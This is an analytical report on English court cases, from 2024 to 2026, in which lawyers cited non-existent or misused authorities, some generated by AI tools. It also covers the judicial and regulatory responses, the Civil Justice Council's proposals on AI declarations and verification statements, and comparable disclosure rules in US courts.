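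Five of the cases cited in the grounds did not exist. Forey attributed four to the High Court and one to the Court of Appeal, and mixed them with real cases. For "El Gendi v Camden" she gave the neutral citation [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a case about a charity's liability for business rates. The grounds also stated that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 required Haringey to house Ayinde while it reviewed its decision, but the subsection only allows a local authority to do so.

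The invented cases were unnecessary. Ritchie asked "Why put a fake case in?" because he thought the medical evidence was strong and the argument that Haringey had ignored it was potentially good.

In October 2024 a deputy High Court judge let the claim proceed and ordered Haringey to house Ayinde in the meantime. Haringey had not responded to the claim by then, and it then ignored the judge's order to file a defence. Nobody seems to have questioned the five cases until February 2025, when Haringey's new lawyer tried to look them up. Courts usually rely on the opposing side to notice bad citations, but this claim had no active opponent for more than five months.

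### "Cosmetic errors"

Haringey's solicitor, Yisroel Greenberg, wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre, and Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal he supervised, each asked Forey for copies that day. On 18 February Greenberg wrote again that the cases did not exist and that Haringey would apply for a wasted costs order. Four days later, Forey told Hussain that she was meeting a colleague and would send the cases shortly.

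She never sent them. Instead, on 4 March, she supplied a draft reply to Haringey, said she was still learning, and asked whether the paralegal or Amadigwe could review it. Amadigwe's only instruction was to change "me" and "I" to "we". The email sent the next day described the mistakes as "cosmetic errors" that were "easily explained", but declined to explain them. It also expressed hope that Haringey was not raising technicalities to avoid serious legal research.

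Amadigwe's small edit turned a barrister's excuse into the law centre's own position. Because the paralegal sent the email, she appeared to have written it.

At the High Court hearing on 3 April, Forey said that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of the principles they established, and that she had "dragged and dropped" El Gendi from the list into the grounds. Ritchie rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist. Haringey's barrister suggested that Forey had used AI. Ritchie could not decide whether she had, since she had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined, but he found that she had included the cases intentionally, "not caring whether they existed or not".

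He held that Forey and the law centre had acted improperly, unreasonably and negligently. He was less sure about negligence than about the other two, and seemed to think it depended on whether Forey had taken the text from AI without checking it. His uncertainty made no difference to the outcome, because any one of the three is enough for a wasted costs order.

Haringey claimed £5,147 for its application. Ritchie allowed £4,000 and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. Haringey also had to pay costs for the housing claim, which had succeeded. Ritchie cut that bill from £21,007.97 to £13,500 for other reasons, then took off another £7,000 because of the citations, leaving £6,500. The five cases therefore cost Ayinde's side £11,000 in total.

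### What Forey told the Divisional Court

Ritchie required Haringey to send the transcript to both regulators, and in May he referred the case under the *Hamid* jurisdiction. Ayinde then gave up his legal privilege, which let Sharp and Johnson read the emails between his lawyers.

Forey's account had changed. She now said she had never kept paper copies in a box and did not think she had said she did. She had compiled her list of cases electronically, from websites she identified, but nobody suggested that the five cases had ever appeared on those sites. The judges could not examine the list because Forey had deleted it on 22 April, after the hearing before Ritchie. She said a senior member of her chambers had advised her to delete it and use a recognised legal search engine.

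She denied using AI for legal research and said she knew it was unreliable. In a second witness statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she added that she might have searched on Google or Safari and taken account of AI-generated summaries without realising what they were.

Forey also told the court about another housing case, in the County Court, in which her grounds of appeal and skeleton argument had cited several non-existent cases. A barrister standing in for her on 10 April had pointed this out to the judge. The judge considered referring Forey to the Bar Standards Board but accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers.

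She admitted negligence and, at the hearing, also admitted that her conduct had been unreasonable, but she did not accept that it had been improper. She argued that the legal principles were sound and that other cases supported them. The citations were compared on her behalf to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. The judges said that this "entirely misses the point". A citation is supposed to lead the reader to a judgment, and the cited judgments did not exist.

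The High Court saw two likely explanations. Either Forey had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and then denied it in a witness statement carrying a statement of truth. Either would be contempt, so she met the threshold for proceedings. Her point about search engines suggests a third explanation: she copied an AI summary without realising it was one, and her denial was honest. The judges noted that she had offered no evidence for this and that her lawyers had not directly argued it. They decided only that she might have committed contempt.

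### Why the court did not start contempt proceedings

Some of the reasons were practical. Contempt proceedings are a poor way to settle complicated factual disputes, and this case involved several. The proceedings would also have concerned only Forey, but the judges had questions about the people who had trained her, supervised her, given her work and marketed her services. Forey said that nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her pupillage. In an email after the hearing, her chambers disputed her account of its supervision.

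Other reasons concerned Forey. She was extremely junior, seemed to be working beyond her competence, and was in difficult circumstances at home and at work. Ritchie had already publicly criticised her, and her regulator was going to investigate.

The judges said their main concern was to make sure that lawyers understood the consequences of relying on AI research without checking it. This seems a slightly odd reason not to prosecute, because a prosecution would have made those consequences very clear. The judges presumably saw that their decision could weaken the warning, since they added that it was "not a precedent" and that other lawyers risked severe sanctions.

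The judges referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, although Ritchie had already referred her and she had reported herself. They wanted the Board to consider whether she had told the truth, how the false cases had reached two courts, whether anyone could recover the deleted list, and whether her supervisors had met the rules on pupillage.

Amadigwe had not deliberately misled anyone, but Greenberg's letter had made the problem clear and he had done too little about it. The law centre did not routinely check its barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to him that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. The judges accepted that the charity was overstretched, but pointed out that legal aid had paid for both a solicitor and a barrister in Ayinde's case. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) notes that the firm represented the charity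 without charge. Amadigwe has since told his colleagues to check every citation a barrister gives them.

### A client's research in an £89.4 million claim

Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company, QNB Capital, for alleged breaches of a financing agreement. The defendants wanted the court to decline jurisdiction or dismiss the claim without a trial. In April 2025 Mrs Justice Dias gave them more time to file evidence, and Al-Haroun applied to set her order aside. Both sides agreed that she could decide this minor procedural point on paper.

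Al-Haroun supported the application with his own witness statement and one from his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, who has no apparent connection with the paralegal in the other case. Dias became suspicious of the authorities cited in the two statements and in letters to the court, and a judicial assistant checked them. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including a decision attributed to Dias herself. Many of the other cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with it.

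Al-Haroun, the client, did the research himself. He said he had used publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had been completely confident in the results. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the citations in his own statement without checking them. Hussain's barrister in the *Hamid* hearing conceded that relying on a lay client's research was "the very last thing" a solicitor should do. The judges called it extraordinary that the lawyer had depended on his client for legal research.

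Another barrister had seen the documents beforehand and advised against making the application, but apparently did not warn that any of the cases were fake. Nobody made a note of the advice, and there was some dispute about what it was.

Abid Hussain admitted the failure, apologised, reported himself to the SRA and stopped doing litigation work. The judges were satisfied that he had not known the cases were false. They observed that a deliberate attempt to deceive Mrs Justice Dias by citing an invented judgment of her own would have been bound to fail. His conduct therefore did not meet the threshold for contempt, though they called it a "lamentable failure".

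| Person | Role | Contempt | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Forey | Barrister for Ayinde | Threshold met, but no proceedings | Bar Standards Board |
| Victor Amadigwe | Solicitor for Ayinde | No basis for proceedings | SRA |
| Sunnelah Hussain | Paralegal at the law centre | Not at fault | None |
| Abid Hussain | Solicitor for Al-Haroun | Threshold not met | SRA |
| Unnamed barrister | Advised against Al-Haroun's application | Not in question | None, though Abid Hussain could still complain |

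The number of fake cases mattered less than the explanation for them. Abid Hussain had put far more false material before the court than Forey had in Ayinde's claim, but he could say where it came from.

### No published disciplinary outcome

By early December 2026, eighteen months after the judgment, neither regulator appeared to have published a disciplinary outcome for Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) described the case of another lawyer, Kumar, as the first in which a lawyer's use of AI had been litigated before it, so the SRA's referrals from June 2025 had not led to a contested AI case there by then. The regulators may still be investigating, or may have closed a case without publishing anything.

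The wait matters more than in an ordinary disciplinary case. The High Court left the disputed facts about Forey to her regulator, and this was one of its reasons for not pursuing contempt. Until the Bar Standards Board publishes its findings, nobody outside the investigation will know where the five cases came from. The Civil Justice Council's approach also depends on lawyers expecting their regulator to act, and they cannot yet tell from these two well-known cases what it will do.

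### What the judges asked of the profession

The judges thought the problem went beyond the individual lawyers. They said heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services in England and Wales, wherever and whenever they qualified, understands and complies with their duties when using AI.

The judgment did not prescribe the measures. The judges probably had in mind something like Amadigwe's new instruction to check barristers' citations, since it gives a second person the chance to catch an invented case before it reaches the court. A firm might also forbid its solicitors to use a client's legal research until someone has looked up every case.

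An appendix described similar cases from England and abroad. In *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, decided a few weeks earlier, a former solicitor appealing against his removal from the profession had cited 25 non-existent cases. He denied using AI but admitted he had not checked them. The judge struck out his grounds of appeal. In *Zzaman*, a tax case, the tribunal had suggested asking an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp and Johnson doubted that this would materially reduce the risk and wrote that the "critical safeguard" was to check the output against an authoritative source.

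O'Mahony called the judgment a "wake-up call to the profession" in a Bar Council blog post, *AI in law breaking down the latest developments*. The law firm Burges Salmon predicted in June 2025 that regulators would take further action, and saw potential for new procedural rules. It mentioned the Civil Justice Council's working group and a similar group in the Technology and Construction Court.

### How the Council used the judgment

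The working group's plans predated the judgment, but many lawyers saw its consultation as a response to it. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents*, for example, describes the consultation as following the fake-citation cases and Sharp's warning.

The Civil Justice Council's interim report opens with Sharp's remark that AI needs oversight and a "regulatory framework" that ensures compliance with professional standards. The report relies on *Ayinde* for its account of lawyers' duties and the court's powers. It also quotes the passage about relying "without question" on lawyers' integrity, which it attributes to Sharp.

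Sharp was repeating what Dias had written when she referred Al-Haroun's case. Dias was explaining why the court had to act after a solicitor gave it 18 non-existent cases, so the passage describes what judges need from lawyers, which they do not always get.

The interim report does not mention the judgment's conclusion that guidance "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence". The judges said more must be done to ensure that lawyers follow the guidance and comply with their duties. Eight months later, the working group nevertheless left guidance to the professional bodies and asked only for a named lawyer on written advocacy.

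Nearly everything in that proposal was already in place when the two cases went wrong. Forey signed the grounds about seven months after the Bar Council issued its AI guidance, and the SRA warned about hallucinations well over a year before Abid Hussain relied on his client's research. The judgment seriously weakens the case for the February proposal on this point, because the judges had examined the same combination of duties and guidance and found that it was not working well enough.

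In other respects, the judgment supports the Council's reliance on professional responsibility. The duty to check AI research followed from responsibilities lawyers already had, and the problem was that lawyers had not complied with them. The judges did not say that lawyers had too few duties or that courts had too few powers. They mainly wanted action from professional leaders and regulators, and their conclusions did not call for an AI declaration or any other change to the Civil Procedure Rules.

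The October recommendations fit the judgment better than the February proposal did. The judges had called guidance alone insufficient. A practice direction would go further because it is part of court procedure, especially if it required lawyers to check their citations. The recommendation that regulators make sure training covers AI also responds to the judges' concern about training. But the judges had asked for urgent consideration of further steps in June 2025, and sixteen months later the group was still recommending that regulators "explore the possibility" of joint guidance.

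### Would an AI declaration have stopped Forey?

Forey has consistently denied using AI for her research. If she had been required to include an AI declaration in the grounds, she would presumably have declared that she had not used it. The deputy judge who read the grounds in October 2024 would have learned nothing useful from the declaration and might have felt reassured by it. Bandla would probably have made the same declaration about his 25 cases.

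If Forey had copied her list from an AI summary on a search page, a declaration form that specifically mentioned such summaries might have made her think about where the list came from and check it. A general question about AI probably would not have, because on her account she did not realise what the summaries were.

A false declaration could also have helped with enforcement, but only if somebody could prove it false. Ritchie could not establish whether Forey had used AI, and two more judges could not settle it either, even with witness statements and disclosed emails. It was easy to prove that the five cases did not exist, so if Forey had signed a verification statement, Haringey could have shown that it was untrue by searching a free database.

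She would have had to look up El Gendi to complete that statement honestly, and its citation would have led her to the dispute about business rates. But Ritchie found that she did not care whether the cases existed, so she might have signed without looking. Checking that the cases existed would also not have corrected her misreading of section 188(3), a real provision.

Forey had signed the grounds, so the condition that written advocacy must name the lawyer responsible for it would have changed nothing before filing. Her signature did make it easier to hold her responsible afterwards.

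### Would it have stopped Abid Hussain?

An AI declaration would have been more likely to help in Al-Haroun's case. The client was open about using AI tools and believed the results were genuine, so he had no obvious reason to hide it. If his witness statement had required a declaration, he might well have told his solicitor, Abid Hussain, about the AI use before either of them signed anything. Hussain would then have had a clear warning about the 45 citations.

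The Council does recommend a declaration for witnesses of fact, who would state that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Al-Haroun could not honestly have declared this, because his statement was full of AI-generated citations. The declaration would cover a statement like his only if the rule committee applied it to statements used before trial, since his supported an application about a deadline.

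A declaration limited to Abid Hussain's own use of AI would have been useless in his statement, because he could truthfully have said that he used none. It would have helped only if it had required him to ask whether anyone else had used AI for the research. Under the October recommendations, a solicitor's statement on a procedural application would generally need no declaration.

Even a verification statement could have missed the problem if it were required only for written advocacy. All 45 citations were in witness statements and letters, not in skeleton arguments or statements of case. Legal argument does not normally belong in witness statements, and the Council's four categories of court document do not include letters. To cover these citations, the duty to verify would have to apply to any document in which a lawyer cites a case to the court.

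## Lawyers' cases after the June 2025 warning

Lawyers have continued to file fictitious citations since the High Court gave judgment in *Ayinde* on 6 June 2025. Judges often rule on a document months after it is filed, and some lawyers they criticised later in 2025 had written their documents before the judgment. To judge whether lawyers' duties and the wide publicity *Ayinde* received made them check their citations, the dates of filings are therefore better evidence than the dates of decisions.

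### A barrister who went back to ChatGPT

Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, a barrister, drafted grounds of appeal in an immigration case on 14 March 2025. He argued that the earlier decision had given too much weight to delay, contrary to "Y (China)", a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. A First-tier Tribunal judge allowed the appeal to go ahead partly on that ground. The appeal went to the Upper Tribunal, which has its own *Hamid* jurisdiction.

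*MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (Lindsley, 2025) describes the hearing on 20 June 2025, two weeks after *Ayinde*. A judge asked Rahman to show him the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*. The citation given for it was that of *YH (Iraq)*, a genuine case about something else. Rahman said he had meant to cite a different case, then suggested another. The European Court of Human Rights had decided that last case three years before Parliament passed the Act under discussion.

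The judges gave the lawyer a copy of *Ayinde* and told him to consider his position over lunch. He used the break to consult ChatGPT, then told them that the citation was correct and named the three judges who had supposedly decided the case. He also handed in nine stapled pages, which were more ChatGPT output, not a judgment.

Four days later Rahman wrote that he had meant to cite YH (Iraq), and blamed illness. He did not admit until July that he had used ChatGPT for both the grounds and the stapled pages. He had not looked for Y (China) in a reliable database on either occasion. The Upper Tribunal found that his letter was dishonest and referred him to the Bar Standards Board. It did not consider contempt proceedings or a police referral appropriate, because it found he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. That finding seems generous for what he did after lunch, since the judges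 had just given him a judgment that explained the danger.

Unusually, Rahman's invented case affected the litigation. The Upper Tribunal found that it had contributed to the decision to grant permission to appeal, and so might have wrongly prolonged the litigation. The tribunal had already referred Rahman to the Board in January 2025 over other concerns, including his basic competence. He wrote the grounds two months later, which illustrates how little a referral protects a court while the regulator is still considering it.

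### Whose name was on the document?

Gordon & Thompson Solicitors cited two fictitious cases in a court application nearly five weeks after *Ayinde*. The firm represented a woman suing Birmingham City University, and on 10 July 2025 it applied to amend her claim. It cited "Qureshi v Qureshi" and "Z Ltd v A Ltd" to argue that courts should generally allow such amendments. When the university's solicitors asked for copies, the firm did not answer directly. It filed a new application without the cases and asked the court to disregard the old one.

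In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), Judge Charman accepted the explanation of the firm's solicitor, Raphael Newton, as genuine, though not entirely adequate. The fake cases had come from a research function built into LEAP, the firm's case management software. According to Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs*, an administrator had drafted the application, signed the statement of truth above Newton's printed name and submitted it without his knowledge. Newton had been ill and had not reviewed the document, and nobody had looked up the cases. At a hearing in October 2025, he was apparently still unaware of *Ayinde*.

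Charman ordered the firm to pay the university's wasted costs, with the amount still to be settled. He thought the failure was mainly one of management. He did not separately refer Newton to the SRA, because he understood that it would hear about the wasted costs order anyway.

A more experienced solicitor made a similar mistake in an appeal over a small claim about the return of goods. AML Legal, the firm acting for the claimant, filed grounds of appeal in October 2025 and a skeleton argument in December. In *Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Grimshaw (2026) found that the cited cases all seemed to exist, but some had the wrong citations and none was on point. A list of authorities also contained the phrase "your client was a litigant in person", which reads like software advising a lawyer.

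A consultant solicitor who had qualified in 1995 took responsibility. He said a paralegal had used electronic research tools, including LEAP's research assistant, and that he had reviewed the resulting summaries without checking the cases. Grimshaw attributed the errors to a reckless disregard for accuracy, not an attempt to mislead. He referred both the consultant and the firm's director to the SRA.

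The director's name appeared at the end of the skeleton argument, where its author would normally sign. She said she had neither written nor reviewed it, and that the firm's software had added her name. Grimshaw found this hard to accept.

These two cases show a weakness in the working group's February condition that written advocacy should name the lawyer responsible. Both firms' documents carried a name, but Newton had not seen the application with his name on it, and the director said the same about the skeleton argument.

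The cases also suggest that legal software, and not just free chatbots, can invent law. Newton said that he had attended training on LEAP without learning that it could produce fictitious cases, and that the Law Society promoted it. He cited a Law Society figure that more than 2,700 UK law firms used the software. Charman thought the firm was probably justified in using LEAP, but not in filing its output without checking it. A declaration naming such a widely used product could have reassured the judge.

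### The invented insolvency rule

Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, cited an invented rule to the High Court while handling a routine application to transfer the cases of an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs. The judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. In a letter of 30 March 2026, the firm replied that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave the court that power, and set out the text in italics. The judge looked up the rule on the government's legislation website and found that it was about something else.

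When the judge asked for an explanation, the firm wrote that the words summarised several provisions and that it had not intended them as a direct quotation. He then ordered the lawyers to explain themselves in witness statements. The firm produced 59 pages of exchanges between a junior solicitor and an AI tool it was piloting. Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, used them to work out what had happened.

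The junior solicitor had asked the tool for the exact wording of the rule, and the tool had made it up. Its replies repeatedly included advice to check the text on the official website before sending anything to the court. The junior sent the letter nine minutes after the last of these replies, apparently without checking. A partner and a senior associate had approved the letter without looking up the rule. Neither knew that the junior had used AI for it. The senior associate said she had not heard of hallucinations, although the firm's AI policy warned about them.

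Mullen criticised the firm and the two supervisors publicly. The firm had already referred itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen did not name the junior, but he considered contempt proceedings against them because the later exchanges could be read as an attempt to create a cover story. He decided that the SRA was better placed to investigate. He wrote that he might have taken the matter no further if the firm had answered his query truthfully and apologised.

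This case offers some support for disclosure, at least inside a law firm. A supervisor who knew the quotation came from an AI tool would have had more reason to look it up. Mullen said junior lawyers should tell their supervisors whether they used AI and whether they checked the results. A declaration to the court might prompt that conversation, but only if the rule covered letters. The application was also uncontested, so there was no opponent to notice the mistake.

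False law has also appeared in witness statements. In *Choksi v IPS Law*, a dispute over £1.5 million that a law firm had been holding for a client's deal, a statement on the firm's behalf cited irrelevant and non-existent cases. Legal Futures' *Law firm faces claim over £1.5m paid out of escrow* reported that the statement's drafting had relied partly on the AI summaries above Google's search results, and that a paralegal had not understood their limitations.

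### Two errors by prosecutors

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most public prosecutions in England and Wales, also acts for foreign authorities in extradition cases. On 3 June 2025, three days before the *Ayinde* judgment, it cited two non-existent cases in an appeal against extradition to Romania. A barrister repeated them in submissions on 12 June, six days after the judgment. Nobody noticed the false citations when the court considered whether to give permission to appeal.

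Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, records that the CPS's skeleton argument of February 2026 left out the two cases without telling the court they were false, although its own side already knew this. The appellants' lawyers raised the problem the next day. The CPS apologised, said that AI was the likely source and accepted that a lawyer had failed to check the document properly. Managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by that lawyer and found no similar errors. Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the apology and did not refer anyone to a regulator.

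Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no indication that Sweeting had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on what action to take. In it, Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks such cases, warned that later readers may assume somebody has checked a citation just because it has appeared more than once.

This outcome is hard to reconcile with the one in *Rodney*, where two solicitors faced referrals over misused but apparently genuine cases in a small claim. Here, prosecutors faced no referrals over invented cases in proceedings that could lead to imprisonment abroad. The CPS did respond within a day when the appellants complained, and its first document predated *Ayinde*. Even so, the difference makes it hard for lawyers to predict when they will be penalised.

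The CPS was before the High Court again in October 2026. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that a senior prosecutor's written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child referred three times to a non-existent case called "R v J". She said she had meant a 2009 decision with a similar name. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error did not affect the outcome, and they did not indicate any further action. They did not say how the citation got into the record, so AI may not have been involved. The record was not written advocacy either, so a rule limited to advocacy would not have covered it.

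### The Upper Tribunal's new form

The Upper Tribunal's immigration judges reported a "considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, despite the publicity for *Ayinde*. They responded by changing the form that starts a judicial review claim in their chamber. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, gives the terms. A legal representative must now confirm, in a statement of truth, that every authority cited in the form or the documents attached to it:

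- exists
- can be found using the citation provided
- supports the proposition of law for which it is cited.

The judges said other forms and directions would change in the same way. A representative who signs the statement in a case with false authorities should "ordinarily expect" a referral to their regulator.

The judges issued the decision on 17 November 2025, though it was published later, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. The new form therefore existed about three months before the working group proposed no further rules for written advocacy. The Upper Tribunal follows its own procedural rules, so the change does not bind the civil courts. But it already requires lawyers in one busy area of practice to sign a verification statement.

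The decision concerned two sets of lawyers who had filed their documents before the form changed. In March 2025, an immigration adviser in the anonymous appellant's case, Tahir Mohammed, cited "Horleston", a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. The citation he gave belonged to a different case, about equal pay. He told the tribunal "unequivocally" that nobody had used an AI language model to draft the grounds. After going through his browsing history, he accepted that AI was the only explanation he could find, and guessed that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident.

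As in Forey's case, requiring an AI declaration would probably have produced only a denial, whereas looking up the citation would have exposed the mistake. The judges asked Google's AI about Horleston in slightly different ways and got several different lists of the judges who had supposedly decided it.

Mohammed also told the judges that he had put client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT, which they regarded as a breach of confidentiality. Having to declare AI use might have prompted him to think about confidentiality earlier, provided the declaration covered work for clients as well as court documents. The verification statement deals only with the law that a lawyer cites.

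The other case, *Munir*, began on 26 June 2025, less than three weeks after *Ayinde*. Four authorities in the grounds were wrong or could not be found. One was a real decision by the judge who read the papers, but the grounds gave it a High Court citation and a ruling he had never made. The solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, said that a junior colleague, who turned out to be his brother, had relied on an old template, blogs and personal notes. Rasheed had not checked the work, although he was the firm's compliance officer. The judges referred him to the SRA.

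Rasheed also said that his staff had no means of using AI. The judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google has access to AI. In their view it didn't matter whether the errors came from "a hapless trainee" or ChatGPT, because the solicitor in charge had to find them. The new form is consistent with that reasoning, since it covers only the citations, unlike the declaration that the Council rejected.

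The requirement that an authority must support the point matters because all the cases in *Rodney* seemed to exist, so a solicitor could have truthfully confirmed their existence and still misled the court. The Upper Tribunal's wording would also have required the solicitor to confirm that the citations worked and that the cases were relevant.

Someone could still sign the new form's verification statement for a solicitor without authority. Rasheed said that another member of staff had signed in his name the old form's statement of truth, which covered only facts, and the Birmingham administrator had done much the same. The new form would also not have covered the invented insolvency rule, which was in a letter. There seem to be no published figures on whether fictitious citations in the Upper Tribunal have fallen since the change.

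### Did the warning make lawyers check?

The filing dates in seven of these cases show which lawyers had a chance to learn from *Ayinde*.

| Case | False or misused law filed | Who noticed first | Consequence for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MS (Bangladesh)* | 14 March 2025 | Tribunal | Referral to the Bar Standards Board |
| *UK* | 17 March 2025 | Tribunal | None beyond the adviser's own report to his regulators |
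| *Tobosaru* | 3 and 12 June 2025 | The CPS's own barrister | Apology accepted |
| *Munir* | 26 June 2025 | Tribunal | Referral to the SRA |
| *Ndaryiyumvire* | 10 July 2025 | Opponent | Wasted costs order against the firm |
| *Rodney* | October and December 2025 | Opponent | Two referrals to the SRA |
| *Cork* | 30 March 2026 | Judge | Public criticism, after the firm referred itself to the SRA |

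Lawyers in five of the seven cases put false or misused law before a court after 6 June 2025, so the existing duties have not stopped the problem. In most of these cases, the lawyers did not deliberately take the risk. Newton did not know about *Ayinde*, Rasheed thought his staff could not use AI, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons had not heard of hallucinations.

The case of the junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons is more troubling because the warnings were on the screen. Another reminder in a code of conduct or on a court form might not have helped.

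*UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026) reported in August that the regulator was looking into possible misuse, including inaccurate citations. In September the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself in an existing disciplinary case, according to *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026). Because he was defending himself, his punishment is weak evidence of what would happen to a solicitor who made a similar mistake for a client.

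### What the case counts measure

Lee knew of only two or three cases in the United Kingdom in February 2025. His tracker had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, as Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, reported, and 100 by 28 October. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, he provisionally divides the entries by who was responsible:

- 64% involved litigants in person, a group in which he includes unrepresented companies and lawyers representing themselves.
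- 18% involved lawyers or law firms.
- 18% were mixed, unclear or of another kind.

Lee warns that the collection includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. The percentages also don't show that litigants in person make more mistakes than lawyers, because nobody knows how many documents each group filed.

Most of the entries come from tribunals, led by the Employment Tribunal with 24% and the First-tier Tribunal with 21%. The High Court, County Court and Court of Appeal together account for 23%. The practice direction the Council wants would therefore apply to fewer than a quarter of these cases, even if it covered litigants in person.

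The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report of the findings, describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The Bureau also counted AI-generated witness statements, and one of its examples involved a police officer, so its total covers more than fictitious citations by lawyers.

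More lawyers and litigants now use AI, so the number of errors can grow even as users become more careful. A rising count alone therefore does not show that professional duties are failing. Suppose lawyers filed 1,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 20 contained invented cases. If they filed 5,000 the next year and 50 contained invented cases, the count would have more than doubled while the error rate fell from 2% to 1%.

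Detection has probably improved as well. A judge who has read *Ayinde* is more likely to suspect AI when a case can't be found. Specialist judges can also spot fake cases more easily, because they know the main authorities in their field and may even have written them. This may partly explain why so many of Lee's entries (16%) come from the Upper Tribunal.

Reporting has changed too. County Court judgments usually go unpublished, but Charman and Grimshaw ordered transcripts at public expense so that there would be a record if the same firms did anything similar again. Without those orders, neither case would have been easy to find. The County Court hears most civil claims but provides only 5% of Lee's entries, so many more errors in that court may never have reached a published judgment.

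The Upper Tribunal's report of an increase is somewhat better evidence than a national tally because its judges see the same kinds of case every week, but the report doesn't include an error rate. A court could measure one by taking a random sample of lawyers' skeleton arguments each year and looking up every authority in them. Comparing the results over time would show whether lawyers were checking more carefully, without anyone needing to know which of them had used AI.

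## Courts abroad that require a declaration

For at least two years, some foreign courts have required lawyers to declare AI use, so there has been time to see how lawyers respond. The Civil Justice Council's interim report described a few of these rules after what it called "a very brief look", but did not examine whether lawyers obeyed them. The best evidence comes from the Federal Court of Canada, which has counted the declarations it has received.

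### A notice on the first page

The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas has the simplest rule. Since 3 September 2024, its *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) has required anyone who prepares a brief, the American counterpart of a skeleton argument, with generative AI to disclose this on the first page under a separate heading. The judge can then order the party to identify the passages prepared with AI.

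The rule requires the same disclosure from a lawyer who takes one sentence from a chatbot as from one who has it write the whole brief. A party who files a brief without a disclosure thereby certifies that no part of it was prepared with generative AI.

The court has amended its local rules twice since then without changing this one. *Special Order No. 2-100* (2025) added a separate rule, and *Special Order No. 2-102* (2026) dealt with lawyers from outside the district who need a local colleague.

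In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), the same court dealt with a lawyer who ignored the rule. He had asked ChatGPT to compare two job descriptions and presented the results in his client's sworn declaration as word-for-word quotations. Eleven of the quotations did not exist. His brief relied on them and did not mention AI. He filed a notice explaining what he had done only after KIPP's lawyers pointed out the problem in their reply.

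Judge Ed Kinkeade found that the lawyer's silence amounted to a false certification. He ordered the lawyer to pay what KIPP had spent on its reply and to take two hours of courses on AI. He also let the client file a corrected brief.

However, Kinkeade based these penalties on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than the disclosure rule. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them. Kinkeade also recorded a breach of the disclosure rule, but he could have imposed the same penalties without that rule.

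### Tools, passages and a certificate

Magistrate Judge José R. Arteaga, of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, asks for much more. The interim report quotes his order of 15 May 2025, which applies to lawyers and to people without them. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing must:

- disclose that they used it
- identify precisely which portions contain the generated content
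- name the tool and explain how they used it
- certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record.

The judge learns where to look for errors and who vouches for the citations. The certificate covers the record as well as the law, so it would have required the Texas lawyer to check his quotations from the job descriptions, which a statement limited to legal authorities would not have covered.

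Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* lists the possible penalties, including fines and referral to the body that disciplines the state's lawyers. The interim report still quoted the May 2025 text in February 2026. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have filed the certificate, or on whether Arteaga now sees fewer false citations.

His order covers only the cases before him. Judge Kai N. Scott, who sits in the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, has a narrower rule. Scott's *Standing Order Re* artificial intelligence applies only when someone has used AI in citing legal authority. A lawyer who has a chatbot draft the factual background must therefore tell Arteaga but need not tell Scott. This difference partly supports the Council's concern about deciding which uses count. England and Wales could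 avoid this inconsistency between judges, because a practice direction would apply to all the civil courts.

### Verified citations in New South Wales

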